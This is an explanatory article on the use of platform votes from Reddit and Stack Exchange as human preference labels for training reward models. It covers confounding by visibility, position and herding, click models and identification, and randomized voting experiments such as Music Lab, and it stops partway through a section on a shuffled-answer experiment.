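# Extracting Valid Human Preference Labels from Platform Votes and Clicks

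## Votes as preference labels and the problem of visibility

A preference label is a record that people prefer one text to another. AI developers use such records to train and test models. The usual label has a prompt, two responses to it, and a mark for the response that somebody liked better. Public platforms hold millions of records that look similar. Users vote comments up or down on Reddit, a site of topic-based forums called subreddits, and do the same to answers on Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. Each reply has a public score, which is its upvotes minus its downvotes (plus one on Reddit). A developer can get a label at almost no cost by treating the question as the prompt, any two replies as the responses, and the reply with the higher score as the preferred one.

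Nobody assigned the voters replies to read, and replies differ in visibility, meaning how many people see them and how prominently they appear. A reply's score depends on its visibility as well as its quality, but a developer wants the label to measure quality alone. Quality here means how strongly readers would favour a reply if they saw all the replies under equal conditions. A high-quality reply in this sense can still be false or strike an expert as poor.

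### How a reward model learns from pairs

Many preference labels end up in a reward model, a model trained on them to score how good a response is. The standard recipe uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B, given prompt x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the number that the reward model gives to a reply. The modelled chance that a person prefers A depends only on how far A's number exceeds B's. If the two numbers are equal, the chance is 50%. A lead of 1 makes it about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts r on the labelled pairs so that winners score higher than losers. The penalty for each pair is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which is about 0.05 when the winner leads by 3 and about 3 when it trails by 3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep learning theory, describes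 this as "logistic regression on reward differences".

Adding ten points to the reward of every reply to the same question changes none of the probabilities. As Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, the data can therefore determine differences in reward but not its absolute level. The formula is old, but developers still rely on it. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model built on a 72-billion-parameter language model and trained with this objective.

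Once trained, the reward model scores answers in place of people. A developer can have a language model write many answers and keep the one with the highest reward, or can use reinforcement learning to train the language model towards high-reward answers. Either way, errors in the labels affect the resulting answers. If the winners in the training pairs won because of their position on a page, the reward model will give high rewards to whatever features of a text correlate with that position.

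### Why developers turned to votes

In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft (2020) used Reddit feedback to teach a chatbot which replies people find engaging. They judged that paying people to label enough conversations would be too expensive and slow, and a large collective vote seemed better suited to judging engagement than a single annotator. From Reddit threads of 2011 and 2012, they built a training set of 133 million pairs. About 41 million of these compared net votes, and the rest compared numbers of replies, lengths of the conversations that followed, or human replies with fake ones. They recognized that timing, the popularity of the thread, social influence and unequal visibility distort the link between feedback and merit, and they restricted their pairs to reduce these distortions.

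A year later, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) used the practice for pre-training, the role it has mostly kept. Its method, preference model pre-training, first trains a model on many easily collected comparisons and then fine-tunes it on a small number of careful human ones. The pre-training data included about 5.8 million pairs from Stack Exchange, 1.1 million from Reddit and 1.4 million from Wikipedia. Raw upvotes determined which reply was labeled as preferred in the forum pairs. Wikipedia has no votes, so its pairs came from edits that other editors had reverted. After pre-training, the model needed fewer human labels to reach a given accuracy.

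Later collections from Reddit, such as the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and *ComPO* (2024), which adapts models to the tastes of particular subreddits, took account of when each comment appeared. The largest effort on Stack Exchange, *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), did not include timing in its rule. It labelled about 15 million pairs by net votes, counting the asker's acceptance of an answer as one more upvote, and trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on them. The researchers, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen team, chose Stack Exchange after a trial with 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the model trained on Stack Exchange pairs chose correctly 84.4% of the time, against 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. More data made the models steadily better at spotting answers with planted errors, and made the largest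 model better at recognising correct ones, but it did not make them better at matching people's subjective choices. The researchers suspect that voters and annotators differ over style, above all length. Even so, adding the vote-trained model to Qwen's own training pipeline raised its in-house scores by 4% to 8%.

By 2026, developers were using votes in varied ways. Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026), in *LLUMI*, built a writing assistant for people who answer posts on r/SuicideWatch. They took preferred and rejected replies from the forum's votes, arguing that expert labels in such a sensitive field are costly and hard to scale. Scott and Roberts (2026), in *KARMA*, trained a reward model on about 400,000 Reddit comments and used it to teach language models to "read the room". The models got better at recognising humour but became less factually accurate. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026)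 uses citations instead of upvotes, labelling the more cited paper in each pair as preferred. A model trained on those labels then rewards another model for proposing research ideas.

Researchers also use votes to test models. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) turned upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, where users post short stories, into 43,827 training pairs and a test set of 2,480 more. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then used LitBench pairs both in the 60,000-pair mixture that trained its reward model and in one of the seven benchmarks that tested it. *LitBench* filters its pairs with some care, but the test treats any distortion that survives the filters as correct, so a model that has learned the distortion gets credit for it. The largest collection so far is also used for both training and testing. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher,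 Huang and colleagues, 2026) assembled 317 million judgments on 2.8 million texts, all "found" rather than "elicited". Nearly 300 million of them are reactions to news tweets and upvotes on jokes.

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) observes that preference data now come from many places, often from AI judges. Votes are not the main source of data for reward models, but they remain the cheapest large supply that comes from people.

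### Two comments in one thread

Suppose that 1,000 readers see comment A and 10% upvote it, giving it 100 votes. Only 200 readers see comment B, but 30% upvote it, giving it 60. A has more votes, but B is the better comment in the sense defined above, because a reader who sees it is three times as likely to approve. If 1,000 readers had seen each comment, A would have received 100 votes and B 300.

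A comment's votes equal its readers multiplied by its approval rate, so the better of two comments scores higher only if its advantage in approval is proportionally larger than its disadvantage in readers. B has three times the approval rate but a fifth of the readers, so it scores lower. With 334 readers, it would have scored slightly higher than the other comment.

Training on this pair pushes a reward model to score A above B, just as a valid label would. Keeping only pairs with a clear margin, a common precaution, does not help. Kim and colleagues, for example, require a gap of at least 15 points, which A clears easily. A large gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but visibility produces large gaps too. When Wang and colleagues sorted Stack Exchange pairs by gap size, models trained on gaps of one or two votes did about as well as models trained on gaps of eleven or more (70.3% against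 70.7%, averaged over their five benchmarks). This is consistent with an effect of visibility, since wide gaps would be expected to give cleaner labels if they mostly reflected much better answers. There are other possible explanations, including that large models tolerate noisy labels well.

### What moves a vote besides the text

The number of readers is only part of it. At least five things can push the score of a comment away from its quality:

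- Posting time: an early comment has more hours in which to collect votes, and it has them while the thread still draws readers.
- Position: people read from the top and many stop early, so the replies that a site places first get extra votes (position bias).
- Earlier votes: a reader who sees that others liked a comment becomes more inclined to like it too (social influence bias, also called herding).
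- Author reputation: a known name or a high points total beside a reply disposes some readers in its favour before they have read it (reputation bias).
- Who chooses to vote: voters select themselves, and those who open a thread and bother to vote may have different tastes from those who read in silence or never come.

These effects reinforce one another. Stack Exchange ranks answers by votes by default, so an answer that gains a few early votes moves up. More people then see it, along with its favourable vote total, and some of them add their own votes. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (Liu, Wang and Lee, 2025) describes the result as a cascade that favours answers that became popular early and buries better ones that arrive later. In the example, the 800 readers B lacked may have missed it because A was already on top when they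 arrived. Randomised experiments have measured the strength of several of these effects.

The effect of reputation on votes is harder to isolate in ordinary data. Scott and Roberts report that earlier research on Reddit found a user's posting history and the time of a comment highly influential in predicting popularity. But an author with a good record may write better comments, in which case the record predicts votes without biasing them. Scott and Roberts's own experiment is more informative. When they gave their reward model such details about each comment in addition to the conversation, it predicted Reddit votes better, but the language models they trained with it were worse. This is a single study with a small reward model of about a billion parameters, but the result is what one would expect if part of a comment's score comes from factors outside its text. It is also a reason not to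 judge a reward model by how well it predicts votes.

Unlike the others, the last item on the list would remain even if every reply had equal exposure. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other users and also like technical detail more. Labels on technical answers then come largely from people who enjoy such answers, and a model trained on those labels may serve everyone else badly. Their example concerns users who rate a chatbot's replies to their own prompts, but readers of a specialist forum select themselves in much the same way.

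### Confounders, counterfactuals and identification

If visibility were random, wrong labels like the one above would be little more than a nuisance. The worse comment would sometimes be seen by more people, but over enough pairs the better comments would still win more often than they lost, so the reward model would learn a noisy approximation of people's true preferences.

A comment's visibility depends partly on when it was posted. People who reply within minutes get more readers than people who take an hour, and they probably also write shorter and less careful comments. Posting time therefore affects both the text and the votes, which makes it a confounder, a variable that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. More data cannot remove the resulting bias, because the errors all go in the same direction. A reward model trained on such a thread would learn that people like hasty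 comments. What counts as a confounder depends on the cause under study. Liu and colleagues study how an answer's rank and displayed votes affect the next vote. Their confounder is the answer itself, represented in practice by its length, which readers can see before they read and which affects the answer's rank and displayed votes as well as the new vote.

The underlying question is how many votes B would have received with A's readers. This is a counterfactual, the outcome the same comment would have had under other conditions. Liu and colleagues ask two counterfactual questions about every answer on Stack Exchange: what if the site had shown it in a different position, and what if it had carried equal numbers of positive and negative votes? Nobody can observe either outcome, since each answer has only one history.

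Sometimes one can work out a counterfactual from what did happen, and sometimes no amount of data will do it. To show that a quantity could be recovered from unlimited data of a given kind, under stated assumptions, is called identification. The two comments show how it can fail. Suppose a dataset gives only the final votes, 100 and 60. Two quite different histories fit it:

| | Readers | Share who approve | Votes |
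|---|---|---|---|
| Comment A | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Comment B, if few people saw it | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| Comment B, if as many saw it as saw A | 1,000 | 6% | 60 |

B is the better comment in the first history and the worse one in the second, but the vote totals are the same in both. Even fifteen million pairs of this kind would not resolve the ambiguity. Telling the two histories apart requires a count of readers, a record of where each reply appeared and when, or an assumption about how readers came to see the replies.

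Paid annotation avoids unequal visibility by design. To check their Reddit-trained models, Gao and colleagues showed each of 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies to five judges, who saw both replies but no votes. Researchers who start from a platform's records have to argue after the fact that visibility was equal, and little is known about what drives the votes. *The Language of Approval* (2025), a study of positive feedback on Reddit, identifies the lack of a causal understanding of such feedback as a fundamental gap. Before training on such data, researchers therefore need to establish what must be true of it for a difference in votes to show a difference in quality, and each method of extracting labels from votes relies on its own assumptions about this.

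## When quality and visibility can be separated in principle

To ask when votes reveal quality, one first needs a more formal definition of it. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, supply one. They suppose that each person has a response Y(x) to every possible text x, including all the texts that the person never reads. The target is the average of these responses over a whole population:

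g(x) = E[Y(x)]

The target quantity is the average response if a random person were shown the text. A dataset of ratings or upvotes instead gives E[Y | X = x], the average response among the people who happened to see it. The two differ when voters select themselves. In Lin and colleagues' example, people who use hate speech are more likely both to read hateful posts and to rate them highly.

Suppose that half of a forum's members are enthusiasts and half are casual readers. A technical reply pleases 60% of the enthusiasts and 10% of the casual readers, so g is 35%. A plainer reply pleases 40% of each group, so g is 40%. But if 90% of the technical reply's readers are enthusiasts, 55% of its readers approve, and it appears to beat the plainer reply easily. Counting readers does not correct this error, because the approval rate per reader is itself misleading. Among enthusiasts, the technical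 reply really is better, so a developer has to decide whose average the label should represent.

If researchers assign texts to people at random, the two averages agree apart from chance differences, because nothing about the readers can influence which text they get. Lin and colleagues point out that crowdsourced annotation often works this way. They also mention Reddit upvotes as a source of numerical responses to text, but those don't come from random assignment.

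They also tested an extreme case. In one of their datasets, people read randomly assembled passages about the Hong Kong protests and rated from 0 to 100 how far the United States should support Hong Kong. The researchers reversed the sign of every rating, as if the most persuasive passages had attracted hostile readers, and trained a model to predict the reversed ratings. They then tuned one language model only on those predictions, much as developers use a reward model, and another on predictions from the true ratings. With GPT-4 as the judge, the first did significantly worse. Combining the bad predictions with the original randomised data prevented the damage. Real votes are unlikely to be this completely wrong, so the experiment gives little indication of how large the harm would be in practice.

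### The assumptions behind a reward model

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list three conditions under which an observed preference between two replies equals the preference people would have if someone assigned them that pair, and votes violate all three.

Lin and colleagues' first condition, consistency, requires the recorded label to be the labeller's own preference for the pair. A pair built from two scores often has no such labeller, because it combines the reactions of two crowds, and many of the voters may have read only one of the replies. Voters also react to more than the text, since Stack Exchange shows them each answer's score and its author's reputation (*Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, 2019). People may react differently to the same answer when its score is 40 than when it is −2, but the final total combines votes cast in both situations. In a footnote, Lin and colleagues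 also assume that one person's response does not depend on which texts other people received. Public voting violates this assumption by design, since each vote can influence later ones.

Unconfoundedness requires that the assignment of pairs to people be independent of what those people would prefer. Forum readers pick their own threads, so this condition fails even before replies are ranked. Sorting by votes makes the problem worse, because the most visible replies are the ones that earlier readers with similar tastes liked.

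The remaining condition, positivity, is that every combination of a prompt and two replies has some chance of reaching a labeller. It is a form of overlap, which requires every item to have some chance of appearing in each of the conditions compared. A late reply in a busy thread may have practically no chance of appearing near the top while people are still reading. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), a survey of research on the site, cites a finding by Gilbert that Reddit users overlooked 52% of the most popular links the first time someone submitted them. Since the same links later did well, probably few people saw them at first. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the votes on those first submissions about what a larger audience would have thought.

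No collection of text could literally satisfy positivity, because there are far too many possible replies. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore restate it in terms of features such as length, tone and correctness. They assume that some set of features captures everything in a text that affects preferences, and that all combinations of those features occur in the data. Forum data may well lack some combinations. Hasty replies tend to be both short and careless, so there may be too few short, careful replies to show whether readers dislike the shortness or the carelessness.

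One study tested how reward models perform when some combinations of qualities are missing from their training data. It generated labels from a known formula with two factors, truthfulness and instruction following, and varied the correlation between them in the training data. On test pairs that reversed the usual relationship, accuracy was 64.5% when the factors had been uncorrelated in training and 57.8% when their correlation had been 0.9. On test pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy hardly changed (69.3% and 67.6%). A developer who tests a reward model only on more votes from the same forum could miss most of such a loss.

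Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Knowing how the data arose can sometimes make up for the lack of random assignment. For ranked lists, the usual substitute is a model of how position affects clicks.

### The position-based model

Researchers who study web search have long used the position-based model. In the form given by Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, it is a simple product:

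P(click on item d at position k) = θₖ × ζ_d

Here θₖ is the chance that a reader examines position k, whatever item is there. The item's appeal, ζ_d, is the chance that a reader who examines it finds it attractive for a given search query. The important assumption is that position affects only whether readers examine an item, and the item itself affects only whether they find it attractive once they do.

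The same model works for votes if appeal means the chance that a reader approves. Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, fitted it to votes by online workers on a list of 100 science stories, which each worker saw in a new random order. They estimated that a story at the top got about five times as much attention as one in the middle. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, adapted the model to Reddit and Hacker News, a technology news site. Outsiders cannot tell how many people viewed an article there without voting, so Stoddard modelled the number of votes in each ten-minute interval. The expected number is again a product, exp(p + q) = exp(p) × exp(q), where p depends on the position and q on the article. Stoddard defined quality as the score an article would get if equal numbers of random users saw each article without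 any sign of earlier votes, which is close to Lin and colleagues' target.

Suppose a thread has two replies, a joke with an appeal of 0.2 and an explanation with an appeal of 0.5. Readers examine first place with probability 0.9 and second place with probability 0.3. If the joke always comes first, it gets a vote from 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of visitors, and the explanation gets one from 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. The joke is ahead, although readers who see both replies like the explanation much more. Anyone who knew the examination probabilities could divide them out, but the log shows only the two rates, and many other values explain those rates equally well:

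| Examination of first place | Examination of second place | Appeal of joke | Appeal of explanation | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Explanation |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Neither |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.17 | Joke |

As with the totals of 100 and 60 votes earlier, more data would not help to choose between the rows.

If the site shows some visitors, chosen at random, the opposite order, the explanation gets 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% in first place, and the joke gets 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% in second. The joke does three times as well in first place as in second (18/6). It is the same joke in both places, so the factor of 3 must be due to position. The same is true of the explanation (45/15). Comparing the two replies in the same place shows that the explanation has 2.5 times the appeal of the joke, both in first place (45/18) and in second (15/6).

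The absolute levels remain unknown, because doubling both appeals and halving both examination probabilities would leave all four rates unchanged. Hogg and Lerman therefore set the visibility of the top position to 1. The ratio of the two appeals is enough for a preference label, since it shows which reply is better.

Three of the four rates are enough to find both ratios. The fourth lets us check the model, because if the joke and the explanation had given different factors for position, the product form would be wrong.

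### How much swapping is enough

In longer lists, items do not all need to appear in every position. *Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves the exact condition for the product model, using a graph in which each position is a point and two points are linked if at least one item has appeared in both positions. Unlimited clicks determine the appeal of every item, up to a common factor, if and only if every point can be reached from every other along the links.

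*Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (Oosterhuis, 2022) gives an example of the problem with separate pieces. Four items appear in two orders, A B C D and B A D C. A and B swap the top two places and C and D swap the bottom two, but no item moves between the two halves. If readers always examine first place, the click rates imply that A has an appeal of 0.9, B has an appeal of 0.8, and C has twice the appeal of D. But C's appeal could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1, so C could be the best item or a distant third. A third order with C or D in one of the top two places would determine C's appeal.

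A model can fit the clicks well and still misestimate appeal. Chen and colleagues simulated a list whose positions formed two pieces and tried three standard ways of fitting the product model. All three predicted the click rates almost perfectly, but their estimates of appeal had correlations of only 0.58 to 0.83 with the true values. One well-chosen swap between the pieces raised the correlations to 0.98 or more. In general, a list in K pieces needs K − 1 swaps.

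The dots can also stand for more detailed display conditions, such as a position combined with a type of search result, but finer distinctions make it harder to keep the dots connected. In a large log of real searches, Chen and colleagues found 20,704 display conditions split into 2,900 separate pieces. Forum votes are likely to be even less connected. If the conditions include a reply's rank, displayed score, age and author's reputation, hardly any two votes will share the same combination. If every observation had its own condition, a model could fit the data perfectly while giving all replies the same appeal and attributing every difference to the display conditions.

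Leaving circumstances out of the model risks confounding, but including them all may make it impossible to identify anything. As a compromise, Chen and colleagues propose merging similar conditions, such as treating scores of 40 and 41 as the same. The possible error grows with the difference between the merged conditions. In the two-piece simulation, merging two neighbouring positions gave a correlation of 0.975 with the truth, almost as good as a real swap.

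### Learning from a ranking that already works

A reward model scores a reply from its text, so it can apply what it learns from one reply to others like it. This makes the requirement easier to meet. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, studied two-tower models, which use one neural network to score the item and another to score its position. The model adds the scores and converts the sum into a click probability with the function σ from the Bradley–Terry formula. Hager and colleagues proved that the same item need not appear in two positions if similar items do and the item network gives them similar scores. A forum's records could thus reveal the effect of first place if comparable replies appear first in some threads and second in others.

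Separating quality from visibility is difficult in practice because the more features a model uses, the fewer items are close to one another in all of them, and a deep network can give very different scores to very similar items. A language model that reads the full text of replies can have both problems. Hager and colleagues suggest using fewer features and simpler networks, but acknowledge that these may describe readers' behaviour less accurately.

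Earlier studies had found that two-tower models got worse as the rankings that produced their training clicks got better. This is worrying for votes, since sorting by votes presumably puts better replies higher, at least on average. Hager and colleagues set out to explain the finding and proved that correlation between position and quality does no harm if the model is identifiable and describes click behaviour correctly. In simulations with a million user sessions, models that met both requirements recovered the true effects of position even from the strongest ranking.

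In one simulation, the two-tower model was misspecified because it had access to only 100 of the 136 document features that the ranking used. Its errors were then related to position, and its estimates of position bias got worse as the order became less random.

Sorting by votes creates much the same situation. Earlier votes reflect the judgment of people who read the reply, perhaps including some who tried its advice and found that it worked. A reward model may be unable to infer that judgment from the text. It will then underrate some good replies, and because those replies tend to be near the top, the fitted model will attribute part of their success to position. Correcting for position would then remove votes they received for their quality. This bias is the opposite of the usual one, so a developer cannot assume that a partial correction is better than none.

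### Where the product form fails

Position can also change what people think of a reply. Readers who trust a site to put good answers first may approve of a top answer that they would have dismissed further down. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, describe this with a formula that has an extra term:

P(click on item d at position k) = αₖ × (relevance of d) + βₖ

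The term βₖ is the rate at which even an irrelevant item gets clicks at position k. In the example of the joke and the explanation, if trust in the ranking leads a fifth of the readers who examine first place and would otherwise reject the reply to approve of it, the joke's rate in first place rises from 18% to 32.4%, and the explanation's from 45% to 54%. Moving up from second place now multiplies the joke's rate by 5.4 and the explanation's by only 3.6. The joke, which is the worse reply, benefits more from trust because more of its readers would otherwise have rejected it. Because the two factors differ, the fourth rate shows that the product form fails in this case.

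*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) applied inverse propensity weighting to clicks, which gives a click more weight the less likely readers were to examine the item. Vardasbi and colleagues proved that such weighting cannot, in general, correct for trust, because trust adds clicks that would have to be subtracted. Their method subtracts βₖ and then divides by αₖ, but it requires estimates of both.

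Oosterhuis showed a limit to corrections of this kind. When the researcher cannot control the display, a method that adjusts each click separately and then averages the results can be right in general only if an item's click rate is a linear function of its appeal. Readers who work down a list and stop at the first item they like satisfy this condition, because their chance of reaching an item depends only on the items above it. The condition fails for readers who look at everything and choose one favourite, as some voters on question-and-answer sites probably do. In Oosterhuis's model of this case, an item's click rate is its appeal divided by the total appeal of all the items shown, including its own. The problem is milder for preference labels than for absolute scores, because two replies on the same page share the same total, so the ratio of their click rates equals the ratio of their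 appeals. Fitting a complete model of reader behaviour avoids the need for linearity, but Oosterhuis found no general guarantee that the fit recovers the true appeals.

Displayed vote counts are harder to deal with. Hogg and Lerman ran their science-story experiment with and without showing each story's existing vote count. People voted for 50% of the stories they opened to read in full when the counts were hidden, and 66% when they were visible. They also opened fewer stories with the counts showing, so part of the increase may come from a change in which stories they opened. Hogg and Lerman nevertheless conclude that the counts changed people's preferences. If so, a reply's appeal depends on the score beside it, which depends on the reply's earlier position.

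This also undermines the swap. When a site moves a reply to the top because of its votes, the reply still has its high score, so any extra votes it then gets could be due to either the position or the score. Replies often change positions on such a site, so the positions may well be connected in Chen and colleagues' sense. But high scores rarely appear in low positions, and even a complete log may contain too few such cases to separate the two effects. Separating them reliably requires someone to set the order or the displayed score without regard to the votes.

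## Randomized experiments on votes and answer order

Several research teams, and Stack Overflow itself, have set scores or positions at random. If comments are chosen at random to get an early upvote, they are no better on average than the others, so a later gap in votes must come from the upvote. The results vary, partly because the experiments changed different things. A false upvote changes only the number beside the comment on a site that lists comments by time, but it also moves the comment up the page on a site that sorts by score.

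### False first votes

In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran a five-month experiment on a large news site similar to Reddit. They randomly assigned 101,281 comments to start with a false upvote, a false downvote or no added vote. The next viewer was 32% more likely to rate a comment positively if it had a false upvote than if it had no added vote. The advantage accumulated, and the final ratings of falsely upvoted comments were 25% higher on average.

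False downvotes, by contrast, had no clear effect on final ratings. They attracted more downvotes, but also upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting an unfair score, and the two roughly cancelled out.

The site listed comments by time, according to Glenski and Weninger (2016), who compare it with Reddit in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*. A false upvote therefore could not move a comment up the page, so the 25% increase is an effect of the displayed score. If the increase were the same for every falsely upvoted comment, one that would have ended with a score of 10 would end with 12.5 and overtake a better comment with 12.

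A displayed upvote can raise a score by bringing in more voters or by making voters more favourable. Dividing upvotes by all votes would correct for extra voters with ordinary tastes, but not for a change of opinion. Taylor's blog post *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* explains how the team distinguished the two effects. They observed the same users many times, so they could check whether the false votes drew a different kind of voter, and they found little sign of that. False upvotes and false downvotes both increased turnout, but the proportion of upvotes also changed within groups of similar users, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

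The effect varied even within this one site. According to MIT News, comments on politics, business, and culture and society showed positive herding, while those on economics, IT, general news and "fun" did not. Users could also mark one another as friends or enemies, which affected how they responded to a false vote. Duncan Watts, a sociologist who had run earlier experiments on social influence, asked whether the positive bias was specific to the site. The IT result makes it particularly hard to justify applying the 25% figure to a programming forum.

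Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit, where votes do affect position. From September 2013 to January 2014, a program looked up the newest post every two minutes and gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing, with equal probability. The vote came after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later the program recorded the score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote. Across 93,019 posts, an upvote raised the final score by 11.02% on average and a downvote lowered it by 5.15%. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015) first reported these figures.

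Most posts ended with a score of 2 or less whatever the program did, and the effect was concentrated among the successful ones. A post the program upvoted was 7.9% more likely than an untreated one to reach a score of 1,000, and 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000. Developers often discard items with few votes, so the preference data they keep comes from the part of the distribution where one early vote makes the most difference.

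Glenski and Weninger attribute the gain largely to visibility. An upvote moves a post up, so more people see it, and most votes on Reddit are upvotes. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't record views or positions, so the 11% combines the effects of a higher position and a higher displayed score.

Their parallel experiment on comments gave almost the opposite result. An upvote did not significantly raise the average final score, but a downvote lowered it by 37.4%. They suggest that in a long thread a single downvote can push a new comment out of the 200 that Reddit shows by default. If so, the people who might have corrected the vote never saw the comment. On Muchnik and colleagues' site, a downvoted comment kept its place, which may be why corrections were common there.

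However, the comment result deserves less weight than the post result. The paper's text gives a sample of 128,316 comments, but its breakdown by treatment adds up to 96,486. Equal probabilities should have produced three groups of about 32,200, but 35,704 comments were upvoted, 31,830 were downvoted and 28,952 were untreated. Chance would almost never produce differences that large. If comments dropped out of the three groups at different rates, the remaining ones may no longer be comparable. The three groups of posts were about as equal in size as one would expect.

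A more recent experiment found no significant herding. In *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) gave one or two anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions on Stack Overflow between June and October 2022, and followed 22,856 questions in all. They mainly wanted to know whether encouragement keeps people contributing. Askers who received the upvotes were 12.9% more likely to answer someone else's question within four weeks. Their questions also got more views, but not significantly more upvotes from other users (p = 0.494, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time).

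So extra visibility does not always turn into extra votes. People who open a programming question are often looking for an answer and may leave without judging the question. The comparison may also be flawed, because users had deleted many questions before the follow-up and were more likely to delete unanswered ones. Among the questions that remained, 20.7% of the untreated ones already had an answer at the start, compared with about 14% of the upvoted ones. If answered questions attract more votes, this imbalance would have hidden some herding. Wachs and colleagues checked that their findings about askers hold even in the worst case of such losses.

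The effect of an early vote ranged from undetectable to a quarter of the final rating, depending on the site, the topic and the kind of item. A developer therefore cannot correct for it by subtracting the same amount everywhere.

### The same songs in eight worlds

A platform's records contain only one history for each item, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created several for each song in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers. Participants could listen to any song, rate it and then download it. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. All download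 counts started at zero.

The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group. Participants in this group saw the songs in random order and without anyone else's opinion, so this measure is close to the sense of quality used for preference labels.

They ran the experiment twice. In the first version, every participant saw the songs in a grid with a new random arrangement, so popularity could influence people only through the displayed counts. In the second, the eight worlds showed the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, much as a forum sorts replies. Inequality between songs, measured by the Gini coefficient (0 if all songs do equally well, close to 1 if one song takes everything), rose in both:

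| | No counts shown | Counts shown, average of eight worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Grid in random order | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Column (sorted by downloads in the eight worlds) | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Success also became harder to predict. In the sorted version, a song's share of downloads differed between two worlds by about 1.3 percentage points on average, compared with about 0.4 points between random halves of the independent group. A 1.3-point difference is large because the average song's share was only 2.1%. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

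Pairwise labels that compare one of the best songs with one of the worst would mostly agree across the eight worlds, but labels for two middling songs could easily differ. More downloads in the same world would not necessarily make the labels more reliable, since each new participant responds to the earlier downloads that produced the ranking. Across many songs the errors would partly average out, because luck decided which songs got ahead early, whereas on a forum confounders such as posting time help decide which posts do.

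Salganik and Watts extended the method in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), an experiment with 12,207 participants. They inverted the displayed popularity, so the least popular songs appeared the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the Music Lab data and argued that the download counts changed which songs people tried, but not which they liked. In their model, a listener picks a song to try based on its title, its place on the screen and its download count, then downloads it with a probability that depends only on the song. Simulations of the model came close to the inequality and unpredictability of the real experiment.

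If Krumme and colleagues are right, dividing downloads by listens removes the effect of popularity. Their evidence is mostly indirect, though. A model can reproduce overall totals and still be wrong about the individual steps, as with the click models that predicted clicks well but estimated appeal poorly.

Hogg and Lerman's experiment with science stories suggests the opposite. Showing vote counts raised the share of opened stories that got a vote to 66%, and to 75% for stories with above-median counts. To rule out that people had merely opened better stories, Hogg and Lerman compared each story with itself, with and without visible counts. Most stories were more likely to get a vote after being opened if the counts were showing. Votes per reader would therefore still be biased here.

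One possible explanation is that a download gives a listener a song to keep, while a vote in Hogg and Lerman's experiment recommended a story as important. Someone deciding what is important may reasonably give weight to what others think. Forum upvotes are probably more like these recommendations than like downloads.

Hogg and Lerman also compared how strongly displayed votes, a story's appeal, and its position influenced voting. Stories in the top quarter for displayed votes got about twice as many votes as those in the bottom quarter, after adjustment for content and position. The same ratio was about 3 for appeal and 4 for position. These figures depend on their model, because the displayed counts were real votes by earlier participants. If the model underestimated the appeal of some stories, the extra votes those stories received would look like social influence.

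The more useful result for labeling may be how well the final votes matched the stories' appeal, which the researchers had estimated mainly from random orderings. When everyone saw the same fixed order, the correlation was 0.45 without vote counts and 0.34 with them. When the story with the latest vote moved to the top, the correlation was 0.77 without counts and 0.79 with them. Showing the counts made no significant difference in either case. The changing order gave more stories a turn near the top, which seems to have mattered much more than whether people could see the votes.

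### Shuffled answers with random scores

Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, ran an experiment with data closer to what developers use. They took questions from a Stack Exchange forum for people learning English and asked each worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to choose the most correct answer to each of ten questions. The page showed either the two or the eight oldest answers, in a new random order for each worker.

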